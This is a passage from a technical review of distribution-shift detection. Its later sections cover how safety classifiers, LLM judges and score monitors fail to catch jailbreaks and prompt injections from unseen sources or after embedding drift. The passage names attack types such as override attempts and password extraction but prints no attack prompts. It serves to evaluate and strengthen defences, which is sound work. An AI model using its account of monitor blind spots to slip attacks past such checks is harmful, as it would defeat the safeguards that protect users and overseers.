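When the distributions are identical, rows from different samples are as similar on average as rows from the same sample, and MMD is zero. Similarity is often measured with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2h²)), where the bandwidth h sets how close two rows must be to count as similar. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. To check whether an estimated MMD could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly reassigns the rows to the two samples at random, recomputes MMD, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original estimate.

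A classifier two-sample test labels each row with the sample it came from, trains a classifier to predict that label, and measures its accuracy on held-out rows. If the samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 held-out rows, the standard error is 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 55% is strong evidence of a shift.

### A reversed correlation

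Suppose two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is +0.8 in training but −0.8 in use. The marginals don't change, so a KS test on each feature can't detect the shift, however many rows there are. Comparing the correlations does detect it, with z about 49 for 1,000 rows in each sample.

MMD can also detect it, but how easily depends on the bandwidth h. With h = 1, MMD² is 0.12. With h = 10, almost every pair of rows counts as similar, and MMD² falls to 0.0002, which is much harder to distinguish from sampling error.

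A linear two-sample classifier fails completely. Logistic regression gives each row a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In both samples this score is normal with mean zero, so a random training row is as likely to outscore a random live row as the reverse. The AUC is therefore exactly 0.5 for any weights. (A hand-picked cutoff could still beat 50% accuracy, because x₁ + x₂ is more spread out in the training data, but logistic regression does not look for one.)

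The product of the features separates the samples much better. With a correlation of 0.8, the two features have the same sign with probability

½ + arcsin(0.8)/π = 0.795.

With a correlation of −0.8, the two features have opposite signs in 79.5% of live samples, as often as they have the same sign in training samples. A classifier that guesses "training" when their product is positive and "live" when it is negative is therefore right 79.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two. No classifier can do better, because the log of the ratio of the training density to the live density is 4.44 · x₁x₂, so the sign of the product always indicates the more likely source. A decision tree can represent this rule by splitting on both features at zero.

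### Shifts that keep the rank correlations

Neither the KS test nor a comparison of rank correlations can distinguish a rank-preserving test set from the real data, even with more rows. Any difference they detect comes from sampling error or small errors in the generator.

Suppose a real table contains two groups of equal size, and the correlation between two standard normal features is +0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. These correlations cancel out, so the overall rank correlation is zero, and a Gaussian copula fitted to the whole table generates independent features. Both features are more than one standard deviation from the mean in 19.5% of the real rows but only 10.1% of the synthetic ones.

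The sign of the product can't distinguish the two tables, since it is positive half the time in both. A better rule is to guess "real" when both features are within one standard deviation of the mean or both are outside it, and "synthetic" otherwise. This rule is right about 59% of the time.

| Diagnostic | Reversed correlation | Rank-preserving change |
|---|---|---|
| KS test on each feature | No difference | No difference |
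| Rank correlation | 0.79 against −0.79 | 0 against 0 |
| MMD² with h = 1 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Linear two-sample classifier | AUC 0.5 | AUC 0.5 |
| Nonlinear two-sample classifier | 79.5% accuracy | At least 59% accuracy |

Even an ideal test on the features misses a change that affects only the labels, as in the earlier parity example, where the real and synthetic features had the same distribution. If both samples have labels, adding the label as another column allows an ideal test to detect the change.

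### The dependency gap in synthetic tables

The choice of two-sample classifier also matters in practice. In *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, Zhang (2026) built a baseline table by drawing each column independently from its real values, which keeps the columns' marginals but removes all dependence between them. On four public datasets, logistic regression could barely tell this table from the real one, scoring between 0.978 and 0.998 on a scale where 1 means the classifier is guessing. Gradient-boosted trees separated the same tables almost perfectly, with AUCs from 0.956 to 0.995. The baseline scored 0.69 to 0.79 out of 1 on a common measure for pairs of columns, which therefore detected only part of the lost dependence.

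Zhang presents this contrast as a replication, crediting Hudovernik, Jurkovič and Štrumbelj (2024) with finding it in relational data and tracing it to logistic regression's inability to represent interactions. Zhang also credits Scassola and colleagues (2026) with the same finding for single tables. The column-wise permutation comes from Yang and colleagues' work on evaluating synthetic tables.

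The new part is a way to divide a two-sample score:

dependence part = AUC(real, synthetic) − AUC(permuted real, permuted synthetic).

Permuting every column in both tables leaves only differences in the marginals, so subtracting the AUC after permutation from the AUC before it leaves the part due to dependence between columns. Zhang applied this to TabbyFlow, a recent neural generator. On census data, the AUC fell from 0.607 to 0.557 after permutation, which gives a dependence part of 0.050. A fresh sample of real rows had an AUC of 0.503. The dependence part was between 0.025 and 0.077 on the four datasets with clear results.

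Comparing correlations would have missed most of this gap. On the three datasets with both numerical and categorical columns, TabbyFlow reproduced the pairwise relations between the two types almost as well as a fresh real sample. The size of the gap also depends on the two-sample classifier. On the census data, the dependence part was 0.014 with 100 shallow trees and 0.067 with 600 deep ones, so only figures from the same classifier are comparable.

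Zhang also fitted a Gaussian copula to the real data, and boosted trees separated the synthetic rows from the real ones with an AUC of about 1. This result is a warning for anyone who builds rank-preserving test sets, although its cause is unclear. Mixed column types can break the copula's conversion to ranks, and Zhang argues that errors in the marginals can't be distinguished from errors in the dependence structure when the AUC is this high.

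Permuting the columns could still have helped. On credit-card default data, the baseline without dependence also had an AUC of 1.000, and the method attributed 0.491 of it to dependence. A tester can run the same check on a rank-preserving test set. If trees can still separate the permuted tables, the marginals do not match and the generator needs fixing.

A larger gap did not always mean worse classifier performance. Zhang trained classifiers on each synthetic table and tested them on real rows. Removing all dependence reduced the F1 score for the rarer class in the census data from 0.709 to 0.102. But when Zhang made TabbyFlow's network eight times narrower, the part of the gap due to dependence rose from 0.050 to 0.099, while the F1 score changed by only 0.002. These classifiers were trained on synthetic data, so the results do not measure how much performance an existing classifier would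 lose under a shift.

### Detecting a shift and measuring its harm

The same shift can greatly reduce one classifier's accuracy without affecting another's. In the reversed-correlation example, suppose a case is positive when x₁ is above zero. Model A uses x₁ and is always right, before and after the reversal. Model B uses only the sign of x₂, so its accuracy falls from 79.5% to 20.5%. A two-sample test on x₁ and x₂ gives the same result whichever model is in use.

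A two-sample test can in principle limit the possible loss. Let A be the accuracy of the best possible two-sample classifier on balanced samples that include the label as a column. For any model of the task,

shift gap in accuracy ≤ 2A − 1.

This holds because a model's accuracy is the probability that it is right, and 2A − 1 is the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions. For the reversal, the limit is 2 × 0.795 − 1, or 59 points. Model B loses the full 59 points, while model A loses none. A trained two-sample classifier may score well below the best possible accuracy, so using its score in the formula can give a limit that is too low.

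A shift that is almost impossible to detect can still be serious. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease and a classifier finds all of them. If a shift affecting only these patients makes the classifier miss every one, accuracy falls by just 2 points. The best two-sample classifier would be right at most 51% of the time, which is within sampling error for 1,000 rows. With a million rows in each sample, by contrast, the KS test flags any D above about 0.002, even if the feature has no effect on the classifier's predictions.

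*What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) argues that people need to understand a shift, not just know that it has occurred, before they can respond to it. One of the paper's tools finds the rows most responsible for a feature being more important in one dataset than in another. This can help an analyst locate the change, but it does not measure how much accuracy a deployed model has lost.

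### Attributing a loss to parts of the distribution

With labelled data from both populations, an analyst can divide a measured loss among the parts of the distribution that changed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that it directly influences. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable. If age affects blood pressure and both affect the risk of death, the factors are

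P(age) · P(blood pressure | age) · P(death | age, blood pressure).

For each subset of factors, the method reweights rows from the original population to estimate how the model would perform if only those factors had changed. To weight a row, it divides each changed factor's probability in the new population by that factor's probability in the original one, then multiplies the ratios together. It gets these ratios from classifiers trained to tell the two populations apart.

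The method then calculates each factor's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the factor's added loss over every order in which the changes could occur. Suppose changing P(X) alone lowers accuracy by 4 points, changing P(Y|X) alone lowers it by 6, and changing both lowers it by 16. P(X) adds 4 points of loss if it changes first and 10 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 7. P(Y|X) adds 6 if it changes first and 12 if it changes second, so its share is 9, and the two shares add up to the full 16 points.

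In the main synthetic experiment, a hidden binary variable G was strongly related to the label in the training population. The model, a logistic regression given three features but not G, relied mostly on the third feature, which revealed G, and was 87.1% accurate. Zhang and colleagues then changed the relationship between G and the label. In one test they also made the first feature useless, but the method attributed the whole performance loss to the change involving G, because the model depended much less on the first feature. When they used the marginal distributions instead of the factors from the graph, the method wrongly attributed the loss to the third feature.

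This experiment used 20,000 rows from each population, and smaller samples can give very inaccurate results. In a simpler simulation with squared error as the loss, the correct share for P(Y|X) was 0.169. Using weights estimated by boosted trees, the estimated share had a mean squared error of 0.014 with 10,000 samples, or a typical error of about 0.12. With 50,000 samples, the typical error fell to about 0.04.

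Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on patients from the Midwest and tested on patients from the South. They had undersampled older patients in the Midwest data to create an age difference, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to that difference. Collecting more data on older patients reduced the performance drop by 36.6%. The exact shares are uncertain because the team used only 250 patients from the South.

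The method also requires a correct causal graph with every variable observed. Data alone generally cannot determine this graph, because the same loss can arise whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. The original population must also contain every kind of case found in the new one. If the original table has no large loans to long-standing customers, reweighting cannot create them, so the method cannot assess the new combinations that make some shifts dangerous.

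### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Labels from a new population are often expensive or slow to obtain, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy without them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can do this for every shift. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be worked out only if the original data, the new inputs and assumptions about the shift together determine P(Y|X) in the new population.

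An invented example shows why. Half of a clinic's patients are ill. A test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so treating its result as the diagnosis is right 80% of the time. At a second clinic, 36% of tests are positive instead of 60%. If this is label shift, 10% of the new patients are ill and accuracy is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

If it is covariate shift, a positive result still means a 75% chance of illness and a negative result an 87.5% chance of health, so accuracy is

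0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

The unlabelled results are identical in both cases, but accuracy falls by 8 points in one and rises by 3 in the other.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that Garg and colleagues propose, uses labelled validation data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of rows below it equals the model's error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of new rows below that threshold. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of validation rows, and 10% of all validation rows have confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 18% of the new rows are below it, the estimated accuracy is 82%. In Garg and colleagues' 2022 tests on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

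ATC assumes that the share of low-confidence rows still matches the error rate. This assumption fails for model B above, which uses only x₂. The distribution of x₂ does not change, so neither does the model's confidence, and ATC still estimates an accuracy of 79.5% when the true accuracy is 20.5%. The assumption can also fail when a ReLU network becomes more confident far from its training data, because the estimated accuracy then rises.

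### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach measures how often different models make the same prediction, which also needs no labels. *Accuracy on the Line* found that OOD accuracy often follows a straight line when plotted against ID accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that, for neural networks, plotting OOD agreement between pairs of models against their ID agreement often gives a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A tester can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. The method should not be used if the agreement rates do not form a line.

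This approach assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line. The paper found that this holds only for neural networks and does not claim that it is universal. The assumption can fail when models make the same mistakes. For example, two models that both predict from the sign of x₂ agree on every case before and after the correlation reverses, but the accuracy of both collapses.

Agreement between models can also help to rank them. *LaF* (Hu, Guo et al., 2022) gives an example of two wildlife classifiers with similar ID accuracies (75.7% and 76.6%) but very different OOD accuracies (76.8% and 65.3%). Its method starts by treating the majority vote of many models as the correct label, then repeatedly updates its estimates of each case's difficulty and each model's reliability. If most of the models rely on the same shortcut, however, the majority vote will be wrong and the method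 may rank the best model last.

### Recent tests of label-free estimates

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifted image and text datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies. The table shows some results for the two approaches.

| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
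|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet with synthetic corruptions | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Re-collected ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.219 | 0.473 |
| Hair colour in an unusual group (CelebA) | 0.392 | 0.162 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group (CheXpert) | 0.052 | −0.530 |

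ID accuracy alone already ranks models well on the re-collected ImageNet test set, so the near-perfect correlations there are less impressive. The last three rows test the group on which models usually do worst. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are confidently wrong on these groups because they rely on shortcuts, such as associating blond hair with women. The CelebA test set has only 180 images, so sampling error also makes the true ranking of models uncertain.

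Confidence can mislead even without a shortcut if it is biased differently for each class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's "negative" predictions are 95% accurate with an average confidence of 97%, while its "positive" predictions are 80% accurate with an average confidence of 62%. If 10% of its predictions are positive, these errors cancel, and average confidence and accuracy are both 93.5%. If the share of positive predictions rises to 40%, and accuracy and average confidence stay the same within each kind, overall average confidence falls to 83% but accuracy only to 89%.

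In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this by calibrating confidence separately for each class and combining several confidence scores. They report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks, and over 50% less on tasks that label individual pixels. They mainly consider changes in how images are acquired, such as different scanning protocols. The calibration uses labelled data from the original population, so it cannot correct for a change in the relationship between features and labels.

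Neither of these recent evaluations used tabular data, on which thresholded confidence did poorly in van Breugel and colleagues' earlier tests.

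## How do shifts affect safety classifiers, and can synthetic tests reveal it?

Safety classifiers can score almost perfectly on prompts from familiar sources and still miss most attacks from a new one. In one experiment, a boosted-tree classifier detected 96% of jailbreaks in a random split but only 26% of those from sources absent from training. A rank-preserving test set can test for some weaknesses, but text has no columns to resample, and generating each class separately preserves many shortcut features.

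### Training data and changing traffic

Developers usually train safety classifiers on a mix of public datasets. The harmful examples include direct requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other material the model processes). The harmless examples include everyday questions, writing tasks and office emails.

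The classifiers that need the least compute count words and pass the counts to a linear model or a tree ensemble. Others are language models fine-tuned on labelled prompts. A linear probe applies logistic regression to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

The text that safety classifiers receive keeps changing. A news event brings new topics, and a launch in another country brings new languages. If a company connects its chatbot to email, the classifier receives long threads instead of short questions. These changes can alter both the inputs and the share that are harmful. A new policy on what counts as harmful also causes concept shift.

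Operators may not notice a shift's effect on a classifier right away. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone labels new examples, which can take days or weeks.

Many collections contain only harmful or only harmless examples. If every office email in the training data is harmless and every role-playing story is harmful, a classifier can predict the label from the format alone.

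### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how well linear probes work on a dataset they weren't trained on. The benchmark has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

Fomin trained logistic regression on 4,096 activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, recorded for each prompt at the end of the user's message. Five-fold cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The leave-one-dataset-out test instead trains on 16 datasets and tests on the remaining one.

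The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Part of this gap may come from how Fomin calculated the AUC. The leave-one-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so it compares malicious prompts scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another. If some classifiers give higher scores overall, the pooled AUC falls even when each one ranks its own prompts well. The five classifiers in ordinary cross-validation are trained on nearly the same mixture, so their scores are easier to compare. In the same study, a small neural network was less than 2 points behind logistic regression in average accuracy but 7 points behind in pooled AUC, which may be a sign of this problem.

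Measuring accuracy separately on each dataset avoids the pooling problem. Six datasets have an official test set, so accuracy on each of these sources can be compared when the source is included in training and when it is left out.

| Dataset | Main content | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
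| SafeGuard | Attempts to manipulate the context | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-playing | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions | 80.2% | 77.7% |

(The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset has only 116 official test prompts.)

When the classifier had not trained on the Enron emails, which are all harmless, its false-alarm rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. When it had not trained on Mosscap, which is all malicious, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. Single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points across five of the six datasets that contain both classes. Fomin excluded the sixth, which is 95% malicious.

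Performance on one left-out dataset is a poor predictor of performance on another. The probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also depended on the language model that supplied the activations. For InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

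Leaving out one dataset can be too easy a test if a similar dataset remains in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. An audit also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, and all of these prompts were harmless. A left-out harmless dataset is therefore not entirely new to the classifier, and the false-alarm rate measured on it may be too low.

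### Evidence of dataset shortcuts

A classifier can exploit a dataset's style only if its inputs contain information about that style. Fomin trained another logistic regression on the same activations to predict which dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features that are meant to be easier to interpret, with only a few active at once.

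This shows that a shortcut is available, not that the safety classifier uses it. To look for use, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. If w is a feature's weight with all the datasets in training and w₋ᵢ its weight without dataset i, its retention is

r = minimum over i of (w₋ᵢ / w).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets. Leaving out one dataset lowers the weight to about 1.9 in most cases, but leaving out one particular dataset lowers it to 0.1. The feature's retention is then 0.05, so nearly all of its weight depends on that dataset.

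Fomin classified 14 of the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked useful in a simple check of activation frequency. The share of features classified as shortcuts depends heavily on the retention cutoff, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

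A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If two features carry the same information, leaving out a dataset can move weight from one to the other without changing any prediction. Taking the minimum retention over many refits makes such features more likely to be counted as shortcuts.

Removing the 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

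A second experiment removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email injections to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify harm, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting and adversarial training, improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

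### Tree ensembles on unseen sources

Fomin's study includes no tree ensembles, but *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests two, LightGBM and a random forest. It also tests three linear support vector machines and three neural language models (DeBERTa-v3, Gemma-2-2B and Mamba-130M). The tree ensembles and support vector machines use TF-IDF features, which record how often a word or short string of characters appears in a prompt and give less weight to those that are common across prompts.

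The team collected 43,523 different prompts from nine sources. With a random split, LightGBM had an F1 score of 0.968 and the random forest 0.960, close to Gemma's 0.974. For the shifted test, the team trained the classifiers on four sources and tested them on 3,296 prompts from the other five.

Only 100 of those prompts were harmless. A classifier that always answered "jailbreak" would therefore be 97% accurate with an F1 score of 0.985, higher than any of the three neural models achieved. The detection rate and the false alarms are more informative. (The table derives some false-alarm counts from published precision and recall, so they may be off by one or two.)

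| Classifier | Harmful prompts detected | False alarms on 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.0% | 0 |
| LightGBM | 26.0% | 3 |
| Support vector machine, words | 27.0% | 7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 47.9% | 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.5% | 21 |
| Mamba-130M | 97.5% | 42 |
| PromptGuard, a ready-made detector | 100% | 100 |

Both tree ensembles missed most of the attacks. Their false-alarm counts are low, but 100 prompts are too few to estimate the rates precisely. Three false alarms are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 8%.

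The TF-IDF features help explain the failure. A word that never occurred in training has no column, so an attack in unfamiliar words becomes a row of mostly zeros. Zeros were common in training, and a tree follows its "word absent" branches until it reaches a leaf. If training prompts without the usual jailbreak phrases were mostly harmless, that leaf predicts "harmless" with high confidence.

Part of the shift may also be in what the label means. Majhi and colleagues say that their data consist mainly of attempts to manipulate a model, such as telling it to ignore its instructions, whereas held-out sources such as AdvBench contain direct requests for harmful help. A classifier that learned to recognise manipulation may not recognise a dangerous request in plain words.

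They report that 72.2% of the attacks received confident "harmless" predictions, but their own results imply a lower figure. The pipeline they tested sends a prompt to Mamba when LightGBM's score is within 0.15 of 0.5. Without Mamba, simple text rules and LightGBM missed 2,307 attacks, which is the reported 72.2%. Adding Mamba caught 397 of these, so LightGBM's scores for those 397 must have been close to 0.5. At most 1,910 attacks, or 59.8%, therefore received a confident wrong answer. That upper limit is still a majority of the attacks, and a pipeline that uses a second model only when the first model's score is near 0.5 would miss every attack that the first model confidently labels harmless.

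Mamba's high detection rate is weak evidence of robustness, even apart from its 42 false alarms. Majhi and colleagues used one trained version of Mamba for all their tests and do not state that its training data excluded the five held-out sources. Exposure to those sources raised Gemma's F1 score on the same test prompts from 0.795, after training on the four permitted sources, to 0.997, after training on a random sample from all nine.

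Another result looks like a set-up error. Majhi and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, detected none of the harmful prompts in any of their tests, and they attribute this to a mismatch between its categories and jailbreaks. But Fomin found that Llama Guard detected 97.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the held-out sources. The difference in model size between the two studies hardly explains a detection rate of zero.

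### Language models as judges

Researchers often ask a language model to judge whether another model's answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four such judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four language models. The answers were replies to 100 harmful requests, some in their original form and others altered by an attack method.

On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often right only about half the time. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On unmodified requests, one judge was right on 45% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. For another judge, the AUC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have fixed the problem.

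These figures describe an unusually difficult set of answers. To save labour, the researchers asked people to label only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 answers are obvious refusals that every judge classifies correctly, and the fifth judge flags the other 100. A judge that is right on 55 of those 100 is 95.5% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on the labelled sample, which is close to chance. Because people labelled only flagged answers, the study also cannot measure how much harm the fifth judge missed.

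The class counts and percentages in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't match. The paper gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 5,205 is 78% of all 6,642 answers. The fifth judge was therefore right on either 22% or 78% of the answers it flagged. The paper also reports that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises, which suggests that 22% is correct.

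Using several judges to label a robustness test does not eliminate shared mistakes. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

### Monitoring scores

An operator without fresh labels can monitor the classifier's scores instead. Leong tested a monitor that compares a moving window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number of scores from the start of the stream. It uses the KS test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

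Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift, so that the largest KS gap exceeded it in about 3% of them. The experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. The shifts included paraphrases, text that mixes English with other languages, and jailbreaks from public databases.

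A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With the smaller window, the alarm came after an average of 39.7 shifted prompts.

Leong says that this does not measure how well the monitor detects lost accuracy, because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless. A good classifier gives harmful prompts high scores, so an alarm may mean the classifier is working. If a perfect classifier scores every harmless prompt 0.05 and every harmful one 0.95, each new harmful prompt in a window of 100 raises the KS gap by 0.01. A threshold of 0.3 then triggers an alarm after about 30 harmful prompts, although the classifier has made no mistakes. A classifier that also scores harmful prompts 0.05 misses them all, but the gap stays at zero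 and the monitor never raises an alarm.

A test for lost accuracy would keep the share of harmful prompts the same before and after the shift, and use labels to check whether alarms coincide with more errors.

The number of prompts the monitor needed to raise an alarm depended on the classifier. On text in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, it averaged 32 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa model and 94 for Llama Guard. The results for long prompts are hard to interpret because the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, which cut off the harmful passage in 200 of the 300 examples and left harmless padding. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on more varied traffic, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

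### Embedding drift

Some safety classifiers take another model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) as input, so updating that model can change the classifiers' inputs even if users send the same prompts. Leong cites Sahoo and colleagues (2026) for the finding that a small drift in embeddings can make such a classifier's accuracy collapse while its confidence stays high.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Every coordinate averages 0.06 for harmful prompts and −0.06 for harmless ones. One coordinate alone is almost useless, but a classifier that adds them all up and predicts "harmful" when the total is positive is right with probability

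Φ(0.06 × √768) = Φ(1.66) = 95%.

An update then lowers every coordinate by 0.12. Harmful prompts now have the embeddings that harmless ones had before, so the classifier detects only 5% of them. Harmless prompts move further from the boundary, and the classifier still classifies almost all of them correctly. If the classes are equally common, accuracy falls from 95% to 52%, but average confidence rises.

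With 100 prompts in each sample, a KS test on any one coordinate would usually miss a change of 0.12 standard deviations. But the total moves by 3.3 standard deviations, so a monitor on the classifier's score would detect the shift quickly.

A rank-preserving test set would not reproduce this failure, because it leaves every marginal distribution unchanged and the drift consists entirely of small changes to the marginals.

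### What to resample instead of words

Permuting words between prompts would mostly produce nonsense, so a tester has to resample numbers that describe the text. The main candidates are hand-crafted features, embeddings and the scores of several classifiers. No published study appears to have tested a safety classifier on a rank-preserving version of any of these, so the following is a proposal with invented examples.

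**Hand-made features** most resemble ordinary tabular data. Majhi and colleagues add eight of them to their word features: two measures of length, the average word length, a measure of repetition, and the proportions of punctuation, capitals, digits and non-alphanumeric characters. With eight features, a generator has only 28 pairwise correlations to reproduce, but it must also respect rules, such as that the proportion of punctuation cannot exceed the proportion of non-alphanumeric characters.

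The probe suits classifiers that use a modest number of numeric features much better than those that count thousands of words. A table with 20,000 word features has about 200 million pairs of columns, and most entries are zero, so almost every rank is tied. Resampling could also produce a row that contains a two-word phrase but neither of its words.

Embeddings are available for any text, but their marginal distributions depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a quarter of prompts lie at each of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in a two-dimensional embedding. The rank correlation is zero, so a Gaussian copula makes the coordinates independent. Half of the synthetic rows then land where there are no real prompts, a quarter at (0, 0) and a quarter spread across the four corners (±1, ±1).

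If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same four points become (±0.71, ±0.71), with all four sign combinations equally common. The coordinates are now independent, so the copula reproduces the real data exactly. The rotation doesn't change any distance between prompts, but it reduces the share of synthetic rows that are unlike any real prompt from half to none.

A common choice is principal components, which are new axes ordered by how much the data vary along them. These are at least reproducible, but a tester should repeat the probe with other rotations to see how much the result depends on the choice of axes.

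Reducing the number of dimensions also makes the correlations easier to estimate. With d dimensions there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs:

| Dimensions | Pairwise correlations | Expected to look significant by chance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 294,528 | about 14,700 |
| 32 | 496 | about 25 |

The last column assumes that all true correlations are zero. Class-conditional generation needs a full set for each class. If a class has fewer than 768 prompts, its estimated 768-dimensional correlation matrix is singular, and the standard Cholesky step fails unless the matrix is repaired.

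Leong found a related problem in a different task. Logistic regression separated old embeddings from new ones perfectly, and its estimates of how common each embedding was became useless. Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components helped.

Even with fewer dimensions, a synthetic embedding may match no possible text. A person can't read a list of 32 numbers and decide whether it is harmful, so nobody can check the label. As a safeguard, a tester could compare each synthetic embedding's distance to its nearest real prompt with the usual distance between neighbouring real prompts, and report the distant ones separately. A tester could also replace each synthetic embedding with the nearest real prompt from a large pool. People can then label the text, but the marginals and correlations match only approximately.

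When a system combines scores from several classifiers, synthetic scores can test the rule that combines them. Five scores have only ten pairwise correlations, and every combination of scores is conceivable. This does not test the classifiers themselves, because they never receive a new prompt.

Suppose a system blocks a prompt if either of two classifiers flags it, and each misses 10% of harmful prompts. In the real data, both miss the same 6% of harmful prompts, perhaps because neither handles a certain language well. In synthetic data generated with a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, both miss only 3.2%, even if the overall rank correlation matches that of the real data. The system would appear to miss about half as much harm on the synthetic data as on the real data. This error is dangerous for a system that relies on each classifier to catch what the others miss.

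### A protocol for embeddings

A tester who wants to try the probe on an embedding-based classifier could proceed as follows.

1. Leave at least one source out, train the classifier on the rest, and fix its decision threshold.
2. Take fresh prompts from the training sources and reduce their embeddings to about 32 principal components.
3. Fit a copula generator to the harmful prompts and another to the harmless ones, then draw synthetic rows from each.
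4. Check the synthetic marginals, rank correlations and distances to real prompts.
5. Score the classifier on the synthetic rows, and measure the synthetic ceiling, the best result that a model trained on such rows can reach on fresh ones.
6. Record missed harm and false alarms separately.
7. Score the classifier on the left-out source and compare the results.

A classifier that expects 768 numbers cannot take 32 components as input. The tester can instead take a real embedding from the same class, replace its 32 components with synthetic ones and leave the rest unchanged. The mismatch between the two parts could itself lower accuracy. As a control, the tester can replace the 32 components with those of another real prompt from the same class. If accuracy falls just as much, the mismatch could explain the loss, and the test provides little evidence about the effect of changing the dependence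 among the components.

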